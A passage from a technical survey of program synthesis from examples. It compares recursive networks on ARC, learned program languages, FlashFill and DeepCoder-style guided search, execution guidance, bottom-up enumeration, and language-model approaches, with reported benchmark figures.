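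ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the model scored 32% on hidden puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. When the staff replaced its two modules with a Transformer of equal size and kept the repeated passes, the score came within about five points of the original. The repetition mattered far more. Going from one pass to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from repetition during training, since a network trained with 16 passes scored more than 15 points higher even when limited to one pass when tested.

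When ARC Prize trained the model on only the 400 evaluation puzzles, it still reached 31%, compared with 41% with the other 560 included. ARC Prize concluded that the model's approach is a form of test-time training, in which gradient descent encodes a program for each puzzle in the network's parameters. Gradient descent is the usual way of choosing the small parameter changes that make up training. The model cannot attempt a puzzle that was absent from training, because it would have no vector for that puzzle.

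*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reduced the design to one two-layer network with 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model. The model keeps two states, y for the current answer and z for working notes. In each round it updates z six times from the question, the answer and the notes, then updates y once from the notes and the old answer. Three rounds make one improvement step, and the model takes up to 16 steps. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and the paper won first prize in the paper awards (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Adding layers made the model worse on Sudoku, which Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes to overfitting, where a larger network memorises its few training cases.

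The figure of 7 million leaves out the separate vector that both recursive models train for every altered copy of every puzzle. mvakde estimates that these vectors add up to more than 300 million trained numbers. Training took about three days on four data-centre graphics processors. The competition's time limit allows only about a hundredth as much training, judging by the step counts and batch sizes in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025). That paper proposes training on public puzzles in advance and only adapting the model during the contest.

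It is doubtful that ARC needs recursion, since mvakde's model has none and matches the Tiny Recursive Model's score. Wang and colleagues themselves saw little gain on ARC from extra passes at test time, and suggest that its puzzles take only a few transformations to solve. With 1,000 training examples, however, the Tiny Recursive Model solved 87.4% of very hard Sudoku puzzles, while the plain Transformer solved none.

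The need for two states is also in dispute. With a single state, Jolicoeur-Martineau's model fell from 87.4% to 71.9% on the Sudoku test. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) made up the drop with one state in which some numbers change quickly and others slowly. Only the slow ones are used to produce the answer. Their version beats the published ARC scores of the Tiny Recursive Model by 5.4 and 0.5 points. They argue that the separate answer state mainly prevented overfitting, by making results pass through something that changes slowly.

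### Learning the language as well

*Searching Latent Program Spaces* by Bonnet and Macfarlane, which won one of ARC Prize's paper awards in 2024, introduced latent program networks. These use gradient descent to adjust a vector that represents the program, which is smaller and easier to search than a network's parameters. An encoder produces the vector from the example pairs, and a decoder takes the vector and a new input and produces the output. At test time, the system keeps both networks fixed and adjusts only the vector, until the decoder reproduces the given examples as well as possible. The decoder does the same amount of computation whatever the vector holds, so the system can't solve tasks that need more steps than the training tasks did.

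Macfarlane and colleagues replace the single vector with a sequence of symbols from an alphabet learned during training. In their Neural Language Interpreter, an encoder produces the sequence and a second network executes it one symbol at a time, changing an intermediate result at each step, so a longer sequence means more computation. One symbol means "do nothing", so short programs fit in the same space as long ones. The system trains only on input-output examples. It generates a program from all but one pair, runs it on the input of the remaining pair, and is updated to reduce the error. A penalty on the number of different symbols encourages reuse.

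Symbols are discrete, and gradient descent needs quantities that can change smoothly. During the search, each position in the program therefore holds a blend of symbols, and the blend sharpens towards a single symbol as the search goes on. The encoder supplies a first guess, and the search starts from many points near it. Leaving out the random noise that the system adds, it looks for

e* = argmaxₑ Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | xⱼ, z(e))

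where e is the set of numbers under adjustment, z(e) is the blended program they produce, and the sum runs over the given examples. In words, it looks for the program under which the interpreter finds the known outputs most probable.

Macfarlane and colleagues tested this on sequences of 20 elements. In one test, the training tasks shift a sequence left by one to five places and the test tasks by six to ten. In another, the training tasks shift it by seven to nine places and the test tasks by one to three. In the third, each training task uses a single operation and each test task combines two. Every system was almost perfect on tasks like those in training. The table shows their accuracy on the unfamiliar tasks.

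| System | Longer shifts | Shorter shifts | Two operations combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction from the examples | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Latent program network, with search | 3% | 0% | 29% |
| Neural Language Interpreter, first guess only | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Neural Language Interpreter, with search | 99% | 100% | 91% |

The model handles longer shifts by combining symbols it learned for shorter ones. Symbol 231 had come to mean "shift by one" and symbol 476 "shift by two", and for a shift of eight the search found a program with four 231s and two 476s. The model's first guess was useless outside the training range, so nearly all of the gain came from the search. The gain also depended on the language. When Macfarlane and colleagues removed either the discrete symbols or the step-by-step execution, accuracy on unfamiliar tasks dropped from 97% to between 1% and 5%.

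These are very small tasks, and repeating a shift is about the easiest way to make a program longer. On the harder DeepCoder list tasks, the interpreter, trained only on examples, was competitive with *ExeDec*, which also trains on the correct programs. The interpreter did better than the latent program network on longer programs and worse when familiar operations came in a new order. Its symbols cannot take parameters, so "add k" needs a separate symbol for each k, and its language has no way to branch on a condition. The search also takes a lot of computation, which Macfarlane and colleagues name as the main obstacle to harder problems.

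### The missing check

The usual objection to direct prediction is that a predicted output, unlike a program, cannot be tested on the observed examples. A direct predictor can list its hundred most probable outputs for "Steve P. Green (9)", but it cannot rule any of them out by checking them against the examples. It also predicts each row separately, so it may apply one rule to the fifth row and another to the sixth. If a network got 95% of rows right and its errors were independent, it would get every row right in only about 74% of tasks with six held-out rows.

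After test-time training, one can measure how well the network reproduces the example pairs, but a good fit is much weaker evidence that it will predict new outputs correctly than it would be for a short program. Few short programs reproduce four rows by accident, whereas a network with millions of parameters can memorise them. Devlin, Bunel and colleagues note that their networks could fit the training examples in every case, however badly they did on new ones. Glass and colleagues saw the same in a one-state recursive model without their changes, which had more than 99% accuracy on its training Sudokus but at most 57.4% on new ones at the end of training. Hiding one pair during training and checking whether the network predicts it is a better test, but when there are only four pairs, this removes a quarter of the training evidence.

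Voting over hundreds of altered copies of a puzzle filters out errors that come from an unlucky orientation or colour, because the same error seldom recurs across the copies. The most common answer therefore tends to be better than any single one. Voting can't correct a network that has learned the wrong rule and applies it to every copy. Suppose a puzzle asks for the shape with a hole to be filled in, and in every example this is also the largest shape. A network that has learned "fill the largest" will give the same wrong answer on every copy of a test grid where the largest shape has no hole. ARC Prize's experiments also suggest that altered copies help mostly during training, since models trained on many copies did almost as well when they voted over fewer.

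A network can also learn to judge its own answers. The recursive models' stopping signal predicts whether the current answer is exactly right, and several groups have used it to choose among attempts. Glass and colleagues report that one group reached 98.75% on the hard Sudokus this way. Learned judging has worked less well on ARC, where a separate classifier trained on correct and corrupted grids and released with *arc tiny transformer models* brought no improvement.

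Learned languages come closest to restoring the check, because the system can run one fixed program on every observed example and compare the results with the known outputs. This check is still weaker than RobustFill's because a neural interpreter runs the program, and it may execute the same symbols correctly on the observed inputs but wrongly on an unusual new one, as the Neural GPU did with its leading zeros.

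## Using a network to guide a search over programs

A search program can check every candidate by running it on the user's examples, so it doesn't have to trust a network's guess. Researchers who favour guided search conclude that learning should only decide which programs to try first. In *DeepCoder*, Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016) argue that predicting hints about a program is an ordinary learning problem. A wrong hint slows the search but doesn't make it fail. The hints can also speed up existing search tools, which researchers have spent years improving.

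RobustFill's beam search also runs its candidate programs on the examples, but it stops after k candidates. A guided search usually continues until it finds a program that fits the examples or runs out of time.

### FlashFill's search

FlashFill can search a large space of programs without a network. Given a row that turns "Laura Jane Jones" into "Jones, Laura", it considers all 78 substrings of the 12-character output and collects every expression that produces each one. For example, "Jones" could be the last run of letters, the third word, everything after the last space, characters 12 to 16, or a constant. A graph then links the substrings end to end, so that every path through it is a program. There are 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways to divide the 12 characters, and most substrings have several possible expressions, but the graph represents all of these programs without listing them individually.

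FlashFill builds one graph per row and intersects the graphs, which leaves only the programs that work for every row. In the row that turns "Frank Lee (123)" into "Lee, Frank", the piece "Lee" could be the last run of letters, the second word, characters 7 to 9, or a constant. Of these, only "the last run of letters" also works for the other row. If no single program works for every row, FlashFill divides the rows into groups and looks for a condition that distinguishes them, since Gulwani's language includes conditionals as well as simple loops.

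Finally, the synthesizer ranks the programs that fit the examples. Balog and colleagues note that a common rule is to prefer the shortest program, and that FlashFill uses a more sophisticated ranker. That ranker learns from tasks with known answers to score the right program above the others that fit.

FlashFill's backwards rules work better on strings than on numbers. Joining two strings is easy to undo because the result can be cut in only a limited number of places, but a sum of 10 could come from any number of lists. FlashFill++, the successor that Microsoft researchers published in 2023, adds dates, numbers and many other functions, some of which are hard to invert. For those, hand-written rules use both the inputs and the desired outputs to propose a few likely intermediate values. FlashFill++ also gives some functions precedence over others, which narrows the search and simplifies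 the ranking.

### DeepCoder

DeepCoder's language works on lists of whole numbers. Each line applies a function to the input or to an earlier result, as in this program from the paper:

```
b = FILTER (<0) a
c = MAP (*4) b
d = SORT c
e = REVERSE d
```

A program that turns [−17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11] into [−12, −20, −32, −36, −68] leaves clues in its output. The numbers are all negative multiples of 4, sorted from largest to smallest. Balog and colleagues trained a small network to pick up clues like these. From five examples, it estimates the probability that each of the language's 15 functions and 19 small operations, such as "*4" and "<0", occurs anywhere in the program.

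The search that makes the best use of these probabilities, "sort and add", first tries every program built from only the most probable functions. If none fits the examples, it adds the next most probable function and starts again.

Suppose, to simplify, that a language has ten functions, that each line works on the result of the line before, and that the program has four lines. There are then 10⁴ = 10,000 programs. Say the network gives `REVERSE` a probability of 0.9, `MAP (*4)` 0.8, `SORT` 0.7, `MAP (*2)` 0.4, `FILTER (<0)` 0.3, and the other five less. If the search adds one function at a time, all four functions it needs are available once it has five, by which point it has tried at most

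1⁴ + 2⁴ + 3⁴ + 4⁴ + 5⁴ = 979

candidates, about a tenth of the total. If the network had put `FILTER (<0)` last, the search would have gone through all ten rounds and tried up to 25,333 candidates. That is two and a half times as many as listing every program once, because each restart repeats earlier work.

Balog and colleagues assume that searching programs of T lines with C functions takes time proportional to C^T. Under this assumption, they prove that adding functions to the search in decreasing order of true probability minimises an upper bound on the expected search time. The network can therefore predict each function's probability separately, without learning which functions tend to occur together.

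"DeepCoder: Learning to Write Programs" reports the time limit each search needed to solve a given share of 500 tasks with three-line programs. The searches without a network relied on how common each function is overall.

| Search | 20% of tasks, without and with the network | 60% of tasks, without and with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 41 ms, 2.7 ms | 314 ms, 110 ms |
| Sort and add | 80 ms, 1.3 ms | 861 ms, 27 ms |
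| λ², an existing synthesiser | 18.9 s, 0.23 s | 84.2 s, 13.5 s |

Depth-first search gains the least because it has to choose a first line before trying the rest, and the network predicts only whether a function occurs in the program, not where. These speed-ups also save little time, mostly fractions of a second, because the language has about two million three-line programs and depth-first search tries about three million a second.

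Five-line programs are a harder test because there are about 10¹⁰ of them. With a network trained on four-line programs, depth-first search took 24 seconds to solve 20% of the tasks, compared with 163 seconds without the network. The guided search took 514 seconds instead of 2,887 to solve 40%, and 2,654 instead of 6,832 to solve 60%. The speed-up fell from nearly sevenfold to less than threefold as the tasks got harder.

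Balog and colleagues also tried a recurrent network that generated the whole program token by token. With beam search, it took 292 seconds to solve 20% of the three-line tasks, compared with 1.3 milliseconds for sort-and-add search. The result is weak evidence against generating programs directly, because the network lacked the attention that RobustFill introduced a few months later, and Balog and colleagues did not rule out that a better decoder would do well.

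### Running each line before choosing the next

DeepCoder's network makes its predictions once, before the search starts. Execution guidance runs the lines written so far and gives the network the results. The earlier example program subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them. After two lines, [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] has become [7, 2], and the wanted output is [14, 4]. The doubling step is easy to guess from [7, 2] but was hard to guess from the original list.

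Zohar and Wolf (2018), in *Automatic Program Synthesis of Long Programs with a Learned Garbage Collector*, built a system called PCCoder on this idea. It writes programs in DeepCoder's language as follows:

1. The network reads the inputs and the wanted output of every example.
2. It gives a probability to every possible next line, including the line's arguments.
3. The system runs a probable line on all the examples and stores the results as a new variable.
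4. The network reads the stored variables and the wanted outputs again and proposes the next line.

The network can hold only a fixed number of variables. When that limit is reached, the system discards the variable that the network predicts is least likely to be needed again. Generated programs provide the training data for this prediction, because they show which variables their later lines use. A beam search keeps the 100 most promising partial programs. If the search fails, the system repeats it with twice the beam width and more choices per line until time runs out.

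On five-line programs, PCCoder took 5, 41 and 259 seconds to solve 20%, 40% and 60% of the tasks, while DeepCoder took 24, 514 and 2,654 seconds. PCCoder was faster even though it has to run a network at every step and so tries far fewer programs per second.

Zohar and Wolf then removed parts of the system and tested it on 1,000 tasks with eight-line programs and a limit of 1,000 seconds per task. The full system solved 83%. Without the intermediate values it solved 4%, about the same as their versions of DeepCoder (5%) and RobustFill (2% to 4%). Discarding variables at random lowered the score only to 77%, so the learned discarding matters much less than the intermediate values.

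These percentages count a task as solved if the program found fits the given examples. A network trained on ten examples per task solved 78% of the tasks when it got ten examples at test time and 84% when it got five. Fewer examples make the task easier because more programs fit them, including wrong ones. Some of PCCoder's solutions would therefore probably fail on a new input, but Zohar and Wolf did not measure how many.

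DeepCoder's language has no explicit branches, so each line has one definite result. *Experiments with a PCCoder extension* (Hernest, 2019) added a function that chooses between two values according to a condition. The training set, the network's size and the search time all roughly doubled, while the success rates stayed about as high.

Karel, the robot language, is harder because its programs contain blocks of code inside loops and conditions. In *Execution-Guided Neural Program Synthesis*, Chen, Liu and Song (2019) run each finished statement on every example and treat the resulting grids as the inputs of a new, shorter task. When the network writes an "if", the system tests the condition on each grid, then uses the grids where it holds as examples for one branch and the rest as examples for the other. Accuracy on Karel rose from around 77% to more than 90%, although part of the gain came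 from combining the programs of several networks.

Even when it uses intermediate results, a system can keep extending a bad partial program for many steps before the search drops it. *Write, Execute, Assess* (Ellis, Nye et al., 2019) therefore trains two networks. A policy network proposes the next piece of code, and a value network estimates the probability that the policy will finish successfully from the current results. Training starts with tasks made from generated programs, so the solutions are known. The system then attempts tasks, and the value network learns from its successes and failures.

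The system searches using sequential Monte Carlo. It holds a population of partial programs, extends each one with a piece drawn from the policy, runs it, and scores the result with the value network. It then draws a new population in which high-scoring programs tend to appear several times and low-scoring ones tend to disappear.

Ellis and colleagues first used their system to draw shapes by adding and subtracting simple ones, such as circles and rectangles. They then applied it to RobustFill's string language, which they modified so that partial expressions also produce a result. They wrote 87 new string tasks because their system already solved nearly all of an earlier set. One task turns "Dr Mary Jane Lennon" into "Lennon, Mary Jane (Dr)". Given the new name "Dr James Watson", the full system correctly returned "Watson, James (Dr)", while beam search without the value network stopped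 at "Watson, James (". Their copy of RobustFill returned the name unchanged.

The full system solved more tasks overall than the alternatives while trying about a tenth as many steps. However, the copy of RobustFill it was compared with had trained on 1.6 million examples (50,000 updates of 32), compared with 96 million for the system's own policy and 256 million programs for the original RobustFill. The comparison probably understates RobustFill's performance. Running partial programs also takes extra computation. In the drawing tasks, the guided system runs its image network at every line, while a system that writes the whole program in one go runs it once. With enough time, the one-go version did about as well as guided versions that lacked either the value network or the population search.

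### Building programs from the bottom up

All of the systems above write a program from its first line to its last. Bottom-up search instead starts with small expressions, runs them, and combines their results into larger ones. *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (Barke, Peleg and Polikarpova, 2020) illustrates this with the task of removing angle brackets from strings such as "a < 4 and a > 0". The language can join two strings or replace the first occurrence of one string with another.

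The search begins with four expressions: the input, the empty string, "<" and ">". Combining these in every possible way gives 80 programs, but the search keeps only 15, because each of the others gives the same outputs on all the examples as a program it already has. The next round gives 1,023 programs and the one after that about 30 million. A solution that needs three replacements is among the 30 million, and the search failed to find it in 20 minutes. When Barke and colleagues had the search try programs in order of their total number of parts instead of their nesting depth, it found the solution in one second.

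Discarding duplicates makes the search much faster, but it also hides ambiguities in the examples. If the user has given only the rows for Smith, Macklin and Jones, "the last run of letters" and "everything after the last space" give the same results. The search keeps whichever it reaches first and discards the other.

Barke and colleagues also wrote a tool called Probe, which learns during the search and needs no training data. When a program reproduces some of the examples but not all, Probe raises the probability of the functions in it, so the search reaches similar programs sooner. Probe solved 91 of 140 tasks within ten minutes, compared with 44 for the same kind of search without guidance.

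CVC4, a leading symbolic solver, solved more tasks than Probe, but its programs were nine times as long on average. On the few tasks with extra data, CVC4's programs were right on 68% of new inputs and Probe's were right on all of them.

BUSTLE (2020), by a group at Google, adds a trained network to bottom-up search. The network compares each value the search has computed with the target outputs and estimates whether the value is likely to help produce them. In the name task, "Macklin" should score well because it appears in "Macklin, Doug", while "DOUG Q" should score poorly. The search treats a low-scoring value as if it came from a larger program, so it combines that value with others later. BUSTLE solved more string tasks than the same search without the network.

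CrossBeam (2022) gives the network more control. The network chooses an operation and picks its arguments from the values computed so far, instead of the system trying all combinations in a set order. The system runs the operation, adds the result to those values and repeats. The network trains on its own searches, so it learns to deal with the mistakes it makes. On string and logic tasks, CrossBeam explored a much smaller part of the space than earlier systems. LambdaBeam (2023) extends the method to small functions, such as "double x and add 1", which the network can build and apply to every element of a list. It did better than neural, symbolic and language-model methods on list tasks.

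BUSTLE's network only scores the values that an ordinary search produces, while CrossBeam's network guides every step of the search. Each candidate therefore takes more computation in CrossBeam, so the system has to find a solution after trying far fewer of them.

### When partial programs cannot be run

Execution guidance needs partial programs that have results. Chen, Song and Tian (2021) point out in *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis* that C does not meet this condition, because a C program has to be compiled before it can run, and a compiler rejects incomplete programs. Even without compilation, a half-written loop has no result in most languages.

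Guided search then loses much of what makes it effective. PCCoder fell from 83% to 4% without its intermediate values, and although that figure comes from a simple list language, there is no obvious reason to expect a smaller drop in C. A bottom-up search can no longer reuse the results of small pieces or spot duplicates among them, and DP-Beam can no longer test partial outputs. DeepCoder's method suffers less because its network reads only the original examples, but it would still lose speed, since its depth-first search reaches three million programs a second partly by storing the results of lines that many candidates share.

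A search can sometimes reject an unfinished program by working out what it could output. *Inductive Program Synthesis via Iterative Forward-Backward Abstract Interpretation* (Yoon, Lee and Yi, 2023) gives an example with four-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 15. The input x is 11 and the wanted output is 3. Suppose a candidate divides some unknown expression by x and then shifts the result one bit to the right, which halves it and drops any remainder. The unknown expression is at most 15, so the division gives 0 or 1, and the shift turns both into 0. The paper's tool, Simba, can therefore reject the candidate without filling in the unknown part.

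Simba also works backwards from the desired output to what the missing part must produce, and it repeats the two steps until neither rules out anything more. It solved 519 of 544 bit-manipulation tasks, compared with 409 for Probe. However, people must write precise rules for how every operation treats partly unknown values. Yoon and colleagues wrote these rules for bits and logic, but leave open whether the method would work for strings or loops.

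Chen, Song and Tian instead train a network to estimate what a partial C program has computed, and it outperforms networks without such an estimate. Because the estimate can be wrong, it cannot safely rule out a candidate as a real run can. Only the finished program can be checked exactly, by compiling and running it.

### Guidance from language models

General-purpose language models learn a great deal about programs from their training data, but they often write poorly in a small language that is rare in that data. According to *Narcissus*, even a strong model with the grammar in its prompt tends to use familiar functions that the grammar lacks. Using the model to evaluate every step of a search would also be too slow, because a search may expand millions of partial programs for one task.

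HySynth (2024) avoids both problems by asking the model for about a hundred programs before the search begins. It counts how often each grammar rule occurs in these proposals, then runs a bottom-up search that tries programs made of frequent rules first. The proposals do not have to be correct. However, the counts do not record where in a program a rule belongs, and a rule that no proposal uses gets such low priority that the search may never reach it.

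The Narcissus system keeps the proposals as syntax trees, in which each function sits above its arguments. It replaces any part that breaks the grammar with a gap, and adds fragments that occur more than once to the language as ready-made pieces. When the search has to fill a gap in a partial program, every rule gets the score

H = s/c + u/n + R + 1

Here c is the number of proposals that match the partial program on the path from the top of the tree down to the gap, and s is how many of those fill the gap with this rule. If c is zero, the first term is zero. There are n proposals in total, and u of them contain the rule anywhere. R is between 0 and 1 and is highest when the program is about as large as the proposals. If ten proposals match the path and eight of them join two strings at this point, the first term for the joining rule is 0.8. The final 1 ensures that no rule scores zero, so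 bad proposals can delay finding the solution but can't exclude it.

The table compares this with unguided search and with counts in the style of HySynth. Each search had a limit of a million programs or 300 seconds per task.

| Tasks | Unguided | Rule counts | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 587 bit-manipulation tasks | 302 | 102 | 350 |
| 100 ARC puzzles | 4 | 12 | 40 |

The collapse on bit manipulation shows that a bad guide can be worse than none. That result may not be entirely fair to HySynth, which takes more proposals per task and so covers more of the grammar. On 70 string tasks, using HySynth's own proposals from GPT-4o, a bottom-up search solved 49 when guided by Narcissus and 48 when guided by the counts. On ARC, the model's raw proposals solved 13 puzzles when they had to obey the grammar, and the search tripled that number. Language models that can answer in any form now do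 far better on these puzzles, which suggests that the restricted domain-specific language is the bottleneck there.

In *ReaComp*, Naik, Mathur and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the search program itself. They collected about 100 records of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, reasoning through tasks, including both successes and failures. A coding agent then read the records and wrote a solver, which it could test and repair. The finished solver is ordinary Python and contains no neural network. For a new task, the system runs the solver first and calls the language model only if the solver fails.

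The string tasks require finding a sequence of replacements, each applied to the result of the one before, so order matters. Replacing "a" with "b" and then "b" with "c" turns "ab" into "cc", but the reverse order gives "bc". On the harder set, with up to 20 replacements, the language model solved 68.4% of tasks with 32 attempts per task, at a cost of $58. The best single solver solved 74.7% and cost 85 cents to build. Seven solvers together solved 84.7%, or 85.8% with the language model as a fallback. On the easier set, with at most five replacements, the language model solved 93.8% and the best solver 80.4%.

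When the agent received the tasks without the reasoning records, the solver's accuracy on the harder set fell from 74.7% to 24.8%. Accuracy also varied by chance, from 51.8% to 74.7% among solvers built from the same records. A program counted as correct if it reproduced the given examples, and it was not tested on new ones.

Naik and colleagues tested the solvers on real data about sound changes between related languages. The solvers reproduced about 70% of the data sets individually and 80% together, but about 30% when they had to use a compact set of rules. Naik and colleagues conclude that the solvers tend to fit individual examples instead of finding general rules.

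### Symbolic tools against language models

Language models may now be good enough to make the search unnecessary. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compares leading symbolic tools with GPT-5 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5-Coder in four areas. The symbolic tools had 10 minutes per task, or 15 for recursive functions. Qwen could make repeated attempts in the same time, and a checker tested each answer but gave no feedback. GPT-5 had one attempt per task.

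| Area | Tasks | Symbolic tool | GPT-5 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers that must obey rules over time | 433 | 396 | 229 | 50 |
| Expressions within a given grammar | 148 | 137 | 143 | 96 |
| Missing parts of distributed protocols | 171 | 140 | 136 | 102 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 | 41 | 39 |

The checker timed out on 42 of the 396 controllers, though the tool's method guarantees that they are correct. The symbolic tools were also faster than GPT-5 in every area. For expressions within a grammar, the solver cvc5, the successor of CVC4, took 1.8 seconds on average when it succeeded, while GPT-5 took 28.7 seconds.

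Most of these specifications are logical formulas rather than examples. A formula might require that every request eventually receives an answer, and a checker can often prove that a program meets it in all cases. The symbolic tools therefore do not face the ambiguity of programming by example. CVC4's 68% on new inputs is a better guide to what can happen when such a solver has only examples. The study also underestimates what language models can do, since GPT-5 got one attempt and newer models are stronger.

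Qwen's failures support the case for systematic search, because it often repeated the same programs and an enumerative search avoids this repetition. It gave 1,159 answers across the recursive functions, but only 165 were distinct. On one task that it never solved, 516 attempts produced two distinct programs.

The results on protocols point in the other direction. Answers had to use a prescribed grammar, which narrows a symbolic tool's search but makes the task harder for a language model. When Egolf and colleagues removed this requirement, GPT-5 solved 149 tasks instead of 136, more than the symbolic tool's 140, and Qwen solved 133 instead of 102.

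## Asking a general-purpose language model for ordinary code

A language model is trained on far more Python than code in any language designed for one research project, so people who favour asking for ordinary code see the domain-specific language as mostly a disadvantage. Li and Ellis illustrate this with text-editing tasks. One turns "18:25:57" into "6PM to 8PM", another numbers the lines of a text, and a third turns "NY" into "New York". RobustFill's language can't express any of these because it has no arithmetic, no loops and no list of American states. The generated Python handles the first task with a date library and the third with a dictionary of state names that the model learned in training.

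Li and Ellis also argue that the model only has to propose programs, because running them on the examples exposes the bad ones. The model's tendency to make things up, a fault in most uses, may even help here, since a wider range of guesses is more likely to include the right program.

### The procedure

1. **Prompt.** The system writes the examples as code. Li and Ellis ask for a function called `edit_text` and list one assertion per row, such as `assert edit_text("john Smith") == "Smith, John"`. The prompt does not describe the task in words.
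2. **Sample.** The model writes K programs, with enough randomness for them to differ.
3. **Execute.** The system runs each program on the observed inputs, with a time limit in case one never stops.
4. **Filter.** It discards every program that crashes, times out or gives a wrong output.
5. **Revise.** If nothing survives, the system shows the model its own code, the wrong output or error message, and the output it should have produced. The model tries again.

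Li and Ellis stop after the fourth step and return one of the surviving programs at random. Coding agents repeat all five steps in a loop. Researchers use both versions on the ARC puzzles. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes the first, and the solver in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) includes the second.

For the column of names, a plausible first attempt is:

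```python
def edit_text(s):
    words = s.split()
    return f"{words[-1]}, {words[0].capitalize()}"
```

This reproduces the rows for Macklin, Jones and Smith, but "Frank Lee (123)" becomes "(123), Frank". Given that failure, the model could repair the second line in at least two ways:

```python
words = re.findall("[A-Za-z]+", s)    # A: keep only runs of letters
words = s.split("(")[0].split()       # B: drop everything from the bracket on
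```

Both versions now fit all four rows, so the filter cannot separate them. Both return "Green, Steve" for the fifth row, but for "Mary O'Brien", A returns "Brien, Mary" and B returns "O'Brien, Mary". The RobustFill program makes the same mistake as A, because an apostrophe ends a run of letters.

*Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2025) uses the unfilled rows to choose among candidate programs, an idea that Devlin and colleagues mentioned but did not pursue. The system runs every surviving program on those rows and groups the programs whose outputs agree on all of them. It then finds the row whose answer would eliminate the most groups in the worst case, and asks a language model which of the competing outputs is right. It discards the groups that gave a different output and repeats the process until one group is left. Choosing between "Brien, Mary"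 and "O'Brien, Mary" is much easier than predicting an output from scratch. Lee and colleagues report relative gains in accuracy of up to 196%, mostly on tasks with a single worked example. The method still needs a correct program among the samples, and repeated sampling tends to produce near-copies, as it did with Qwen, so they first ask the model for a list of different algorithms and then for code for each one.

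A program can also pass the filter without containing any rule. A Python dictionary that maps the four names to their four outputs fits the examples but fails on Steve Green. Such a program can't be written in RobustFill's language because the language has no conditions. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function with f(8) = [2, 2, 2], f(12) = [2, 2, 3] and f(30) = [2, 3, 5]. The function computes prime factors, but a chain of "if n is 8, return [2, 2, 2]" also reproduces every example. A restricted language rules out many such programs in advance.

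### Fine-tuning on generated tasks

In 2024, Li and Ellis found that prompted models, including GPT-4, were poor at programming by example. They then fine-tuned the 7- and 33-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek Coder, an open model trained on source code. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on one kind of task.

Training data was hard to find because, although the web is full of programs, few come with matching inputs and outputs. Li and Ellis put a few programs from a small seed set into a prompt and asked a language model for similar new programs, with inputs to run them on. They then ran the programs to get the outputs, so the data did not depend on the model predicting the outputs correctly. This gave them 10,000 tasks from 50 list functions, 10,000 from 40 text-editing tasks, and 32,000 from 200 drawing programs. RobustFill had far more training programs, but these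 tasks look more like something a person might want, and the model had already been trained on the programming language.

Two of the three domains, list functions (such as subtracting the smallest number from every element) and text edits, resemble code that is common online. In the third, less familiar domain, the program moves a pen to draw a given picture. The model receives the picture as a 32-by-32 grid of digits showing how dark each patch is.

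On the list tasks, the fine-tuned models beat the best symbolic search and GPT-4. They solved 90% of the drawing tasks, more than systems that also received a description of the picture in words. On Microsoft's PROSE text-editing tasks, the larger model's generalisation accuracy was 82%, compared with 33% for FlashFill in Excel for Mac. FlashFill had scored 92% on the RobustFill test set, so these figures depend heavily on the tasks. The model wrote at least one correct program for 88% of the tasks, so choosing at random among the programs that fit the examples lowered its accuracy by about six points. FlashFill++ reaches 100% on that more generous measure. The test was a little lenient because some tasks had only one held-out example.

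The model almost never got a program right on its first try. It needed tens or hundreds of samples, which took a few minutes per task on a workstation graphics card. Li and Ellis concede that this is impractical for someone with a laptop and a small one-off job. The examples guided the model's guesses, since the number of samples a task needed depended much more on how probable the model found the solution after reading the examples than before.

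Fine-tuning helped less when the test tasks were unlike the seeds. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 76% of PROSE tasks when the seeds were other PROSE tasks, but 59% when they came from SyGuS, an easier collection of text edits. Li and Ellis partly fixed this by letting the model attempt the unfamiliar tasks, adding the programs that worked to the seeds, generating new training tasks from the enlarged set and training again. Accuracy rose by about ten points or more in every domain, and the number of unfamiliar drawing tasks solved roughly tripled. On the text edits, they used all the available test cases to decide which programs had worked, which is more feedback than four rows of a spreadsheet provide. Tasks that resembled something the model could already sometimes solve became easy, but tasks unlike any of those stayed unsolved.

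### Prompted models against older table tools

The earlier conclusion about prompting was soon overturned. In *PBE Meets LLM*, Zhang and Park (2025) gave GPT-4o an example table before and after it was rearranged, asked for a Python function, and tested the function on new tables. They compared GPT-4o with Foofah, which searches over a list of table operations, and with Microsoft's PROSE tools. Their score gives partial credit for each correct cell, so it is a looser measure than generalisation accuracy.

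The older systems, PROSE and Foofah, each did much better on their own tasks than on the other's. PROSE scored 94.9% on its own tasks and at most 28.6% on any of the four groups of tables in Foofah's collection. Foofah scored at least 66.7% on each of those groups and 30.0% on PROSE's tasks. GPT-4o, with one attempt, scored 82.4% on Foofah's collection and 75.5% on PROSE's. Its overall score was 79.7%, compared with 57.1% for Foofah and 47.3% for PROSE, but no version of GPT-4o matched PROSE on PROSE's tasks.

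Showing the model its wrong output and a list of errors from a second GPT-4o call raised the overall score to 84.6%. Running Foofah first and calling the model only when Foofah failed gave the best result, 86.3%. Zhang and Park report that a simpler form of retrying scored 78.6%, slightly worse than a single attempt. That figure must be a mistake, since it is supposed to be the average of five scores that are all above 81%.

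Many of the remaining failures came from ambiguous examples. In one, the task was to merge rows numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4 into a single row. GPT-4o's program used those numbers as positions in a list, and it crashed on a new table whose rows were numbered 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. In another, the task was to extract the year an author died. The program turned "2-Dec-65" into 2065, although in the example "6-Nov-62" became 1962.

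### Letting the model choose the examples

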